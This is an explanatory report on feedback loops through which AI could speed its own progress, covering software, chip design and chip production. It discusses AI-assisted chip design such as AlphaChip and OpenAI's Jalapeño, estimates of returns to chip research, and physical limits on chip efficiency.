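# Feedback loops in AI hardware, chip production and physical industry

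## Which feedback loops could drive AI progress?

In an AI feedback loop, AI systems help make better AI, or more of it, which then helps with the next round. The best-known loop runs through software, where AI systems help train their successors by writing code and running experiments. Other loops run through hardware, where AI could help design the specialized chips it needs, build the factories that make them and supply the electricity they use. If these loops were strong enough, AI's own work might make AI capabilities rise very fast, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A related idea is the industrial explosion, in which physical output grows rapidly once machines can make more machines without human labor.

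The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the first of these ideas in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", that machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. The classic version of the scenario concerns software, but Good's argument applies to hardware too. A leading AI project today needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a better "machine" could be a better training method, a better chip, or a quicker way to build a chip factory. The argument leaves out the step of turning a design into a working product, which takes little time for software but years for a factory.

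### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the Oxford research institute Forethought, groups the feedback loops by what AI improves.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and methods used to make better AI, using the chips that already exist. For example, an AI system might find a training method that needs less computation. A company could then use that method to train a more capable model, which would look for the next improvement. Parts of this already happen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research,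 though, and the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much lower, at 26 percent in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work that makes each chip better. For example, an AI system might rearrange a processor's circuits so that the chip performs more calculations per second. An existing factory can make the new design, so the loop doesn't require more factories. A company then trains a better model on the new chips, and that model works on the next design.

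In the chip production loop, robots mine and transport raw materials, then build and run a chip factory. The extra chips train and run more AI systems, which design better robots to build the next factory.

So the chip technology loop raises the quality of chips and the chip production loop raises their quantity. Human engineers and builders have been doing both for a long time. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by a research group that tracks trends in AI, the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is a factor of 2.5 a year. The performance of a single chip has grown by about 1.6 times a year since 2015, and if it kept to that rate, better chips and more chips have contributed about equally. (The split is rough, since any quarter's shipments mix old designs with new ones.)

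### How an AI chip gets made

The supply chain starts with chip design. Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design them. Most of these companies have no chip factories, so they send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer whose factories, or fabs, print the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

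A fab consists largely of equipment made by other companies. The most complex is the EUV lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus. These machines can weigh 165 tons, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

The logic, the part of the chip that calculates, needs a very fast supply of data. This comes from high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce in their own fabs. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging, placing them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them with dense, short wiring. Data centers install the finished chips by the thousand. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven running continuously, and by late 2025 AI data centers had a total power capacity in the tens of gigawatts. Epoch AI points out that without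 that power, the chips sit unused in warehouses.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest link in this chain, and which link is slowest changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory ran short, a shortage that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Logic was less of a problem, because the four leading American designers used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers and could outbid the makers of phones and PCs for more. A chip production loop would have to expand all of these links together, because robots that built only logic fabs would soon produce more wafers than the memory supply could match.

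### Time lags and the order of automation

Each loop has a built-in delay. The main delay in the software loop is training a leading model, which takes about three months, although developers can improve a finished model much faster by fine-tuning it. Introducing a new chip technology into fabs and printing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a new fab takes years.

These are central cases, and the time each loop takes can vary widely. A new chip design can often go straight into production, while an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until someone has built and installed the new machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software tools around itself, to decades, for a successor to EUV lithography. Ord thinks the very short loops would probably run out of improvements quickly, since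 they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

Ord distinguishes a loop's generation time, the time one full turn takes, from its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If one turn takes time T and multiplies capability by a factor g, the doubling time is T divided by the base-2 logarithm of g. A loop that takes three years per turn and multiplies capability by eight each time has a doubling time of one year, and so does a loop that takes three months and adds 19 percent per turn. A fab's long delay therefore doesn't necessarily make growth through fabs slow, because growth also depends on how much each turn adds. In some simpler models, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is impossible if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, however much each turn adds, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

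Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data. The loop's short delay also gives them a strong reason to start there. Research on chip technology is mostly thinking too, but the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Specialists outside AI companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on from master to apprentice. Chip production involves many kinds of physical work, across mining, construction and manufacturing, so automating it requires advanced robots.

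The Anthropic figures fit the first step of this order. The later steps are less certain, and the boundaries between steps will surely be less clear than in this scheme. For example, chip design has a quick turnaround, like software, so AI could take it over well before it takes over research on lithography machines. Forethought also expects the delays to shrink as AI from the faster loops finds quicker ways to do the slower work.

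### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

A loop that starts early would presumably keep running when the next one starts. That leaves three main cases.

- In a software intelligence explosion, AI takes over the work of AI researchers, and better software alone is enough for rapid and accelerating progress. The stock of chips could stay as it is.
- In an AI-technology intelligence explosion, software alone is not enough, but software and better chips together are. AI does the research of the chip industry as well, and people can still do the physical work.
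- In a full-stack intelligence explosion, progress needs all three loops, including robots that build and run fabs.

The software case could be the most sudden, and the full-stack case would probably be the least sudden. Even if AI automated chip research and software research on the same day, it could be retrained several times before the first improved chips arrived, so software would drive most of the early progress. If the software loop turned out too weak to sustain an explosion, either of the other cases could still follow, but more slowly.

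People who expect this kind of acceleration disagree about which loop matters most. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes two camps. One, which includes many computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers, expects software to drive an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots taking over later. The other, which includes many economists, gives software a minor role and expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly each loop runs into diminishing returns.

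### When does a loop accelerate?

Comparing the loops requires a common unit, and researchers often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. For example, twice as many chips running software that needs a third as much computation for the same result gives six times the effective compute. Forethought wrote in 2025 that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, which means it doubled roughly every three and a half months.

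A positive feedback loop does not always accelerate. The loop supplies more workers, but improvements also take more work as the easy ones run out. The outcome depends on whether the number of workers or the work required grows faster. The usual measure is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. Cumulative research is the total done over time, so 200 people add twice as much to it in a year as 100 people do.

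Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling, four. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each new doubling takes.

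| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | about 0.6 | slowdown |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2, then 2, then 2 | 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 | about 1.7 | acceleration |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. In the top row, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, but the workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. In the bottom row, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers while the workforce doubles, so each takes three-quarters as long as the last. When r is 1, the extra workers exactly offset the extra difficulty. In general, each doubling in the toy model takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

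Progress that is slowing in this sense can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Acceleration also eventually ends, because r falls below 1 as a technology approaches its physical limits. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population as a historical example of acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food, and they also came up with better ways to farm.

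The evidence on AI software favors acceleration but is not conclusive. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r in three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, after full automation and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. In two of the three fields, however, the 90 percent range extends below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on that growth. If so, r is lower for a fixed stock of chips, and hardware matters more than the central values suggest.

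An r above 1 may not be enough to keep a loop accelerating either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the standard models allow any number of researchers to work usefully at once. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell concludes that a loop will keep accelerating only if the ability to divide up research grows along with the number of researchers. Hardly anyone has measured how fast that ability grows.

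Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill very roughly estimate the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip technology added and 90 percent with all three loops. The odds rise because the loops' r values add up in their model. The estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human causes of delay, so the actual chance of acceleration is lower in each case.

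### The wider industrial loop

The chip production loop already includes a good deal of industry, since fabs need mines, transport and construction. In an industrial explosion, the robots would also build more robots, power plants, vehicles and factories for everything else, so physical output as a whole would grow. Chips would be one product among many, but robots need them to run, so an industrial explosion contains a chip production loop.

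Chip output can grow for a time without industrial expansion, by taking a larger share of the industry that already exists. The leading AI chip designers used 11 percent of advanced logic wafers, so in principle they could have expanded their share about ninefold before needing a new logic fab, if memory and packaging had kept up. Past that point, more chips require more fabs, and eventually growth in the industries that supply them. 80,000 Hours argues that demand for chips would also come to depend on robots. Without robots, thinking would at some stage become so plentiful that another chip would earn less than it cost to make. Robots would give the extra AI systems physical work to do.

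Physical production also has an advantage over research on r. Twice as many robots, with twice as many machines and factories, can make about twice as much by doing the same thing twice, whereas writing the same research paper twice is worth no more than writing it once. This puts r for production near 1 before anyone improves the robots, and improvements would raise it. Scarce materials could lower it if each additional ton took more work to extract, although Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

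## How far does AI already improve chip design?

AI is now useful at almost every stage of making a new chip. It contributes most to work done entirely on a computer, and much less to research on how to manufacture chips.

Engineers begin a chip project by choosing the architecture, which covers how many calculating units the chip needs, how much memory, and how data will move between them. They then write logic code, which specifies what each circuit does, and verify the code by simulating it. Next, they create the physical layout, which gives every part a position and wires the parts together. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to the manufacturer. The manufacturer turns it into masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, and makes the chip with a process that its own researchers spent years developing.

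Chip design takes more effort with each generation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that chip complexity grows roughly 50 percent a year and design productivity about 20 percent. At those rates, the engineering effort needed for a new chip grows 25 percent a year and doubles in about three years. Some of the work that AI saves will therefore only keep projects from getting longer.

The evidence on AI's contribution to chip design is easy to overrate. An improvement measured on a test circuit may never reach a product, and one that does may save very little time or power.

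### Architecture and logic code

People still decide what a chip is for and make the main tradeoffs. AI helps them compare options, for example by simulating how a language model would run on each candidate design. Borivoje Nikolić, a chip researcher at Berkeley, told Tom's Hardware that the work still involves a lot of human guidance.

AI can do more by itself in logic code, because software can quickly check whether a small circuit is correct and estimate its size and speed. Nvidia's PrefixRL (2021) used this feedback to learn by trial and error how to design adders and similar arithmetic circuits. In a benchmark, its 64-bit adder was 25 percent smaller than an equally fast one from a leading commercial tool. Nvidia then put nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits into a commercial chip, the H100, but didn't report how much faster or more efficient they made the whole chip.

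Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works on code more generally. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an already well-optimized arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming TPU. According to DeepMind's own paper, however, the ordinary design tools also found this saving at a later step, so the finished chip probably gained little or nothing from AlphaEvolve's change.

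### Verification and design agents

A fault found after tape-out can mean new masks, new wafers and months of delay, so design teams spend much of their time looking for faults beforehand. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. All three companies now sell or preview AI agents that can write tests, run simulations and trace errors.

Cadence said in June 2026 that its agent cuts a five-week verification process to less than a day (Leodex, *Cadence ChipStack AI Super Agent cuts chip verification from weeks to hours*, 2026). This is a vendor's figure for one part of a project, and Cadence planned only early access for the second half of the year. Synopsys has seven specialized agents, which Downing expected to become generally available by the end of 2026 (*Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*,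 2026). Synopsys is also working with OpenAI on a model trained to operate its tools (Uko, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, 2026).

*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) points out that these agents still depend on the older software. This is partly a strength, because a conventional simulator can catch many of an agent's mistakes, and the same checks can serve as a training signal. Getting examples to learn from is harder. *RSI 的新闭环* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese industry analysis, identifies data as one of the main barriers, because most real designs never leave the companies that made them. Some startups therefore build practice environments in which models carry out engineering tasks and are graded on the results.

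### Physical layout and the AlphaChip dispute

AI's longest and most contested record in chip design is in layout. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described the method later named AlphaChip. It places macros, the large ready-made blocks of a chip, most of which hold memory. A neural network puts them on a grid one at a time, and a conventional algorithm then fills in the much smaller logic cells. The network gets a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires, and it adjusts its choices before the next attempt. Google first trained the network on earlier chip blocks so that it could apply what it had learned to new ones. The paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months.

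Other researchers struggled to confirm this because Google's chip data were secret and the company had released only part of the code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the missing parts for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In their tests, the rebuilt system usually did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random moves and keeps mostly the good ones. Igor Markov, who worked at Synopsys, argued that the original comparisons were unsound and that AlphaChip had benefited from starting positions from a commercial tool.

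Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. The first objection is serious, because learning from earlier blocks was central to the method. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best conventional tools. Showing that would take an open test with full training on both sides. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed the complaints and let the paper stand with an addendum.

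Google's use of the method in its own products is clearer. The company applied AlphaChip to 10 blocks of the TPU v5e and 25 blocks of a later TPU, Trillium. In the Trillium blocks, the wires were 6.2 percent shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers. Shorter wires generally use less power and carry signals faster. But Google hasn't said how much the change improved the whole chip, and it compared AlphaChip with its engineers rather than with rival software.

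Commercial layout tools have seen more use. Synopsys's DSO.ai searches for combinations of design-tool settings that make a chip faster or more efficient. Tom's Hardware reports that it has been used in more than 100 production tape-outs, and that customers including STMicroelectronics and SK Hynix have seen productivity gains of over three times and power savings of up to 25 percent. Those are the vendor's figures. Nvidia automated a narrower job, the layout of standard cells, which are the tiny building blocks it reuses across its chips. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, told Communications of the ACM that this used to take 8 to 10 people weeks or months and now takes one GPU a single night. The saving is large, but the task comes up mainly when Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process.

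The AlphaChip team has since founded a startup, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate chip design further. Huxiu reports that investors valued it at $4 billion in its first major funding round, which shows high expectations but is not evidence of how good its chips will be. Huxiu also expects such companies to have trouble getting data, because established chip designers may see them as competitors.

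### Masks and manufacturing processes

Making a mask takes a lot of computation. The features on a modern chip are so small that light blurs them, so software has to distort the pattern on the mask until the printed result comes out right. Nvidia's cuLitho, which TSMC began moving into production in 2024, runs these calculations on GPUs instead of CPUs. Nvidia says 350 GPU systems can replace 40,000 CPU systems. Most of that gain comes from faster hardware. Generative AI roughly doubles the speed again by proposing a nearly correct mask, which conventional physics software then refines. Engineers still have to make the physical masks and inspect them for defects.

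Process development is the hardest stage to automate. Researchers at TSMC work out how to deposit, etch and clean layers of material in many hundreds of steps, while those at ASML improve the machines that print the patterns. A logic designer can test thousands of circuits overnight in simulation. Simulation also helps process engineers, but it doesn't capture everything that happens inside an etching chamber, so they often have to run real wafers. These take weeks or months to pass through a fab, and the full effect of a small change to an early step may show up only at the end.

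*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023) measured part of this difficulty. Researchers at Lam Research, which makes etching equipment, set up a game in which players had to find the right settings for etching a hole in a simulated process. Each trial cost play money. Algorithms that started from nothing rarely beat the best human engineer. When that engineer made the first rough adjustments and an algorithm did the fine tuning, the cost fell by about half. Today's AI systems can draw on far more physics than those algorithms could and would presumably do better at the start, but they would still need the trials.

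Another obstacle is that AI companies don't have data such as TSMC's process recipes and records of failed experiments, which are among the industry's most valuable secrets. Even those records would be incomplete because, as Forethought notes, researchers pass on some know-how in person. A manufacturer could avoid much of the secrecy problem by using AI in-house, and some already do. Intel, for example, uses machine learning to find out why chips fail and how to raise the share that work. This makes its engineers more productive but is a long way from replacing them.

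### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is the most complete example so far of an AI developer using its own models to design hardware. It runs trained models, and Axios notes that OpenAI didn't design it to train new ones. Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and TSMC manufactures it.

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this type. The usual time is 18 to 24 months, but the two figures may not start from the same point. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts the nine months from the first logic code, and the architecture already existed as a concept in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring, which is still very fast for a company's first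 chip.

AI wasn't the only reason. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one custom chip to the next, and Shan and colleagues also credit a strong team, pragmatic decisions and plenty of money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives the most specific estimate of the time AI saved. In Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he describes about 20 improvements that people would have needed another month to find. Experts had already expected many of the models' other suggestions. The month saved is a small part of the difference between nine months and two years.

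The models also changed the circuits themselves. OpenAI reported a 56 percent improvement over a human baseline on one type of multiplier, and a 10 percent reduction in the area of the matrix unit, which does most of the chip's arithmetic. If we assume matrix units cover 30 percent of the chip, the reduction would free 3 percent of its total area. In November, OpenAI described further work on AMD hardware. It also described tests in which GPT-6 Astra improved small processor cores, but these tests are benchmarks, while the Jalapeño circuits are in working silicon.

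OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Jalapeño uses a newer generation of memory than Blackwell, and OpenAI built the whole system around running language models, so AI-assisted design doesn't explain the whole gain. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, think Nvidia's newer Rubin chip would be a fairer comparison.

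### From finished design to installed chips

Jalapeño reached tape-out in late 2025, and samples were running in the lab in early 2026. In August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start installing it by the end of the year. On that schedule, the wait from finished design to first installation would be about 13 months, longer than the nine months OpenAI advertised for design. A rough breakdown might be four months to make masks and sample chips, four to test them and fix problems, four to manufacture and package the first production batch, and one to install it.

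The table shows what happens if those 13 months stay fixed while design gets faster, starting from 21 months, the middle of the usual range.

| Design time | Wait after tape-out | Total | Speedup of the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 13 months | 34 months | none |
| 16 months | 13 months | 29 months | 1.2 times |
| 9 months | 13 months | 22 months | 1.5 times |
| 1 month | 13 months | 14 months | 2.4 times |

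Cutting design time from 21 months to nine makes design 2.3 times as fast, but the whole cycle only 1.5 times as fast. Even instant design would make the cycle at most 2.6 times as fast. Better simulation could shorten the rest of the cycle somewhat by catching faults before tape-out, since a faulty chip may need another round of masks and samples.

Chip companies start developing the next generation before the current one is finished. In August, OpenAI was already well into developing the second generation of its Jalapeño chip and had started on a third. With enough overlapping projects, a company can release a chip every year even if each one takes three years. Faster design would then mainly let it start each project later, with better AI tools and a better idea of which models the chip will run. If chips keep improving by about 1.6 times a year, getting each design into use a year sooner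 makes the newest installed chips about 1.6 times as good at any given date. This gain happens only once. For chips to keep improving at a faster rate, AI would also have to find larger improvements or find them more often, which depends on the returns to chip research.

New chips also take time to raise a company's total computing power by much. OpenAI (2025) announced a plan with Broadcom to finish installing 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029. If a new chip does 1.7 times as much work per watt but gets a tenth of a company's electricity, total computing power rises by only 7 percent.

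AI can avoid most of this wait by writing better code for chips that are already installed. OpenAI's AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as code by human experts. AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These gains belong to the software loop, and a company can use the new code as soon as it passes its tests.

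## How much chip progress does more research buy?

From the 1970s to the 2010s, each doubling of the chip industry's research effort came with about five doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. Few other technologies have responded so well to research. AI might not get the same returns, because it can multiply the thinking in chip research more easily than the experiments, and because today's transistors are approaching physical limits.

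### Estimating r from Moore's law

The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Nobody has a full record of all past chip research, so economists usually divide the growth rate of chip performance by the growth rate of yearly research effort. This works because if yearly research grows at a steady rate, cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate.

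*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a study of research productivity across the American economy, provides the standard data. It measures chip progress by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. To measure research effort, it adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divides the total by the pay of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year.

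Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years and research effort doubled just over four times.

The economists express this through a parameter for diminishing returns, β, in the equation

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever. The higher β is, the faster researchers' productivity falls as the technology improves. When growth is steady, β is the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of the technology, or 1/r. For chips, β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the economy as a whole, the published version of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) puts β at 3.1, so r is about 0.32. A doubling of research therefore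 goes with five doublings of transistor counts, but only about a third of a doubling in the economy's overall productivity.

### Why ideas can get harder to find while r stays high

The same study is better known for the discouraging finding that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. This is compatible with a high r because the 18-fold increase built up over some 21 doublings. Each doubling needed only 15 percent more research than the last (2^0.2 times as much). In the wider economy, each doubling of productivity needs almost nine times as much research as the last (2^3.1).

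Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, at 6.8 percent a year against about 5 percent, because the industry went through its doublings quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand explains the pace, since better chips are useful almost everywhere and companies therefore kept expanding their research even as each researcher achieved less.

A 15 percent increase is small for an AI workforce, because chips that are twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers. This is the main reason to think the chip technology loop could be strong.

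### Adjusting the estimate for AI researchers

The historical r comes from a period when the industry's spending on people, laboratories and materials all grew together, whereas AI would mainly add thinking. Davidson and colleagues try to correct for this and other differences in a rough calculation. They also start from an r of about 5, but they take it from an earlier estimate by Davidson that was based on computing power per dollar, not transistor counts.

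They first assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research. If AI doubles only the thinking, chips improve by 60 percent as many doublings as they would if every input doubled, so r falls from 5 to 3.

They then double it to 6 because a better chip helps AI research in two ways. A chip twice as fast can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, and it also lets a company train a larger model, so each copy does better work. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run doubles the output per unit of computing power one to two times. The calculation uses the lower figure of one doubling.

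The next adjustment lowers r to about 4, because researchers have probably used up many of the easier improvements since the period the data cover. In Bloom's equation, each doubling is already harder than the last by a constant 15 percent. This cut allows for the possibility that the percentage has risen, and its size is a judgment. Finally, Davidson and colleagues cut r further, without giving a number, because many experts think the current way of making chips is close to its limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1", and estimate a roughly 65 percent chance that the chip technology loop could accelerate by itself.

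The two steps that matter most are the 60 percent share, which is an assumption, and the doubling from 3 to 6. The doubling measures how much more research a better chip can do, which matters for the feedback loop but doesn't make chips easier to improve. The table shows r under other assumptions. All the figures include the cut by a third for past decline, but not the further cut for limits.

| Thinking's share of chip research | r if better chips also make each AI more capable | r if better chips only run more AI |
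|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 4 | 2 |
| 30 percent | 2 | 1 |
| 15 percent | 1 | 0.5 |

r is still above 1 if only one of the two assumptions is too generous by a factor of two. If both are, r is 1 even before it is reduced to account for limits.

### Whose research counts

The starting figure of 5 also depends on whose research the economists include. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, effort grows by 4.8 percent a year and r rises to about 7. With a broader count, effort grows by 7.6 percent a year and r is 4.6. Counting only Intel gives 13.6 percent and an r of 2.6, but this is a poor guide to the industry because it mostly reflects Intel's growth from a small company that did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

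All of these counts leave out some causes of progress. Bloom and colleagues note that chipmakers may have benefited from advances in other fields, such as materials science. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, since outside help would make chip researchers look more productive, and the study still found a steep decline in productivity. But it would make r too high as an estimate of what chip research could achieve alone.

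Capital spending raises a similar problem. Chipmakers made chips denser by building more expensive fabs as well as by doing research, and they could afford those fabs because the chip market kept growing. If these factors caused a fifth of the progress, for example, the r for research would be 4 instead of 5. When progress is measured by price, some of the gain also comes from production experience, which tends to lower costs as cumulative output grows.

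### What recent data show

Transistor counts are only a rough guide to how much AI work a chip can do. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter grew by 49 percent a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, and Epoch AI's more recent *AI energy use* still puts the rate at roughly 40 percent a year. In an older set of data, Epoch AI found doubling times of 2.1 years for performance per dollar and 3 years for energy efficiency.

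So chip progress has not obviously slowed since 2014, when Bloom's data end. To calculate r from these trends, we also need the growth rate of research effort. If research effort had kept growing at 6.8 percent a year, r would be between about 3.4 and 5.9. It has probably grown faster during the AI boom, as chip companies have hired heavily. At 15 percent a year, r would be between 1.5 and 2.7.

The price data have weaknesses too. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the trend depends heavily on one change of generation. Prices also include Nvidia's large profit margin, which can change without any change in technology. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, which came out in 2016. Over nine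 years, that is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

These figures use the peak speeds manufacturers list, and performance on real work may follow a different trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of both increases came from buying more chips, but the gap between them suggests that peak speed leaves out a lot of what makes hardware useful for agents.

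### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even a correct historical r could mislead, because human researchers and their laboratories expanded together. The adjustment from 5 to 3 treats extra thinking as a partial substitute for extra experiments. Ten times as much thinking would then have the same effect as expanding all of chip research fourfold (10^0.6), and a thousand times as much would match a 63-fold expansion.

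If a project spends 60 percent of its time on thinking and 40 percent waiting for test wafers, and each stage must finish before the next begins, thinking ten times as fast would make the project about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant thinking would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

Architecture and logic design are probably closer to the first case, and process development to the second. AI could still help with process development by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one, and a company could run more wafers in parallel if it had the equipment. But with a million AI researchers and only today's test fabs, the millionth researcher would add far less than the historical r implies.

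How quickly research grows also matters. Bloom's data describe research that grew gradually over four decades, while AI might multiply it within a year or two. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden doubling of research could lead to more duplicated work than a gradual one. In a robustness check, they assume that research output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. Under that assumption, a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would make progress 5.6 times as fast. Trammell raises the same concern about dividing up research in general.

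### How much room is left?

As chips approach physical limits, r must eventually fall. For decades, much of the progress came from making transistors smaller, which is getting harder. The industry's roadmap once projected that the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighboring lines on a chip, would reach 8 nanometers in 2028. A later edition moved the date to 2033, according to the forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, although the post also found that transistors were still improving faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that shrinking will probably stop by the time the key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers, about the width of three silicon atoms.

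Chips can improve in other ways after that, so energy efficiency is a better measure of how much further they can improve. The ultimate limit for ordinary computing is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat a computer gives off when it erases a bit of information. For example, an AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, and because the circuit keeps no record of which one did, it must give off the lost information as heat.

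Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that a calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. That allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so their energy efficiency could in theory improve about 3 million times.

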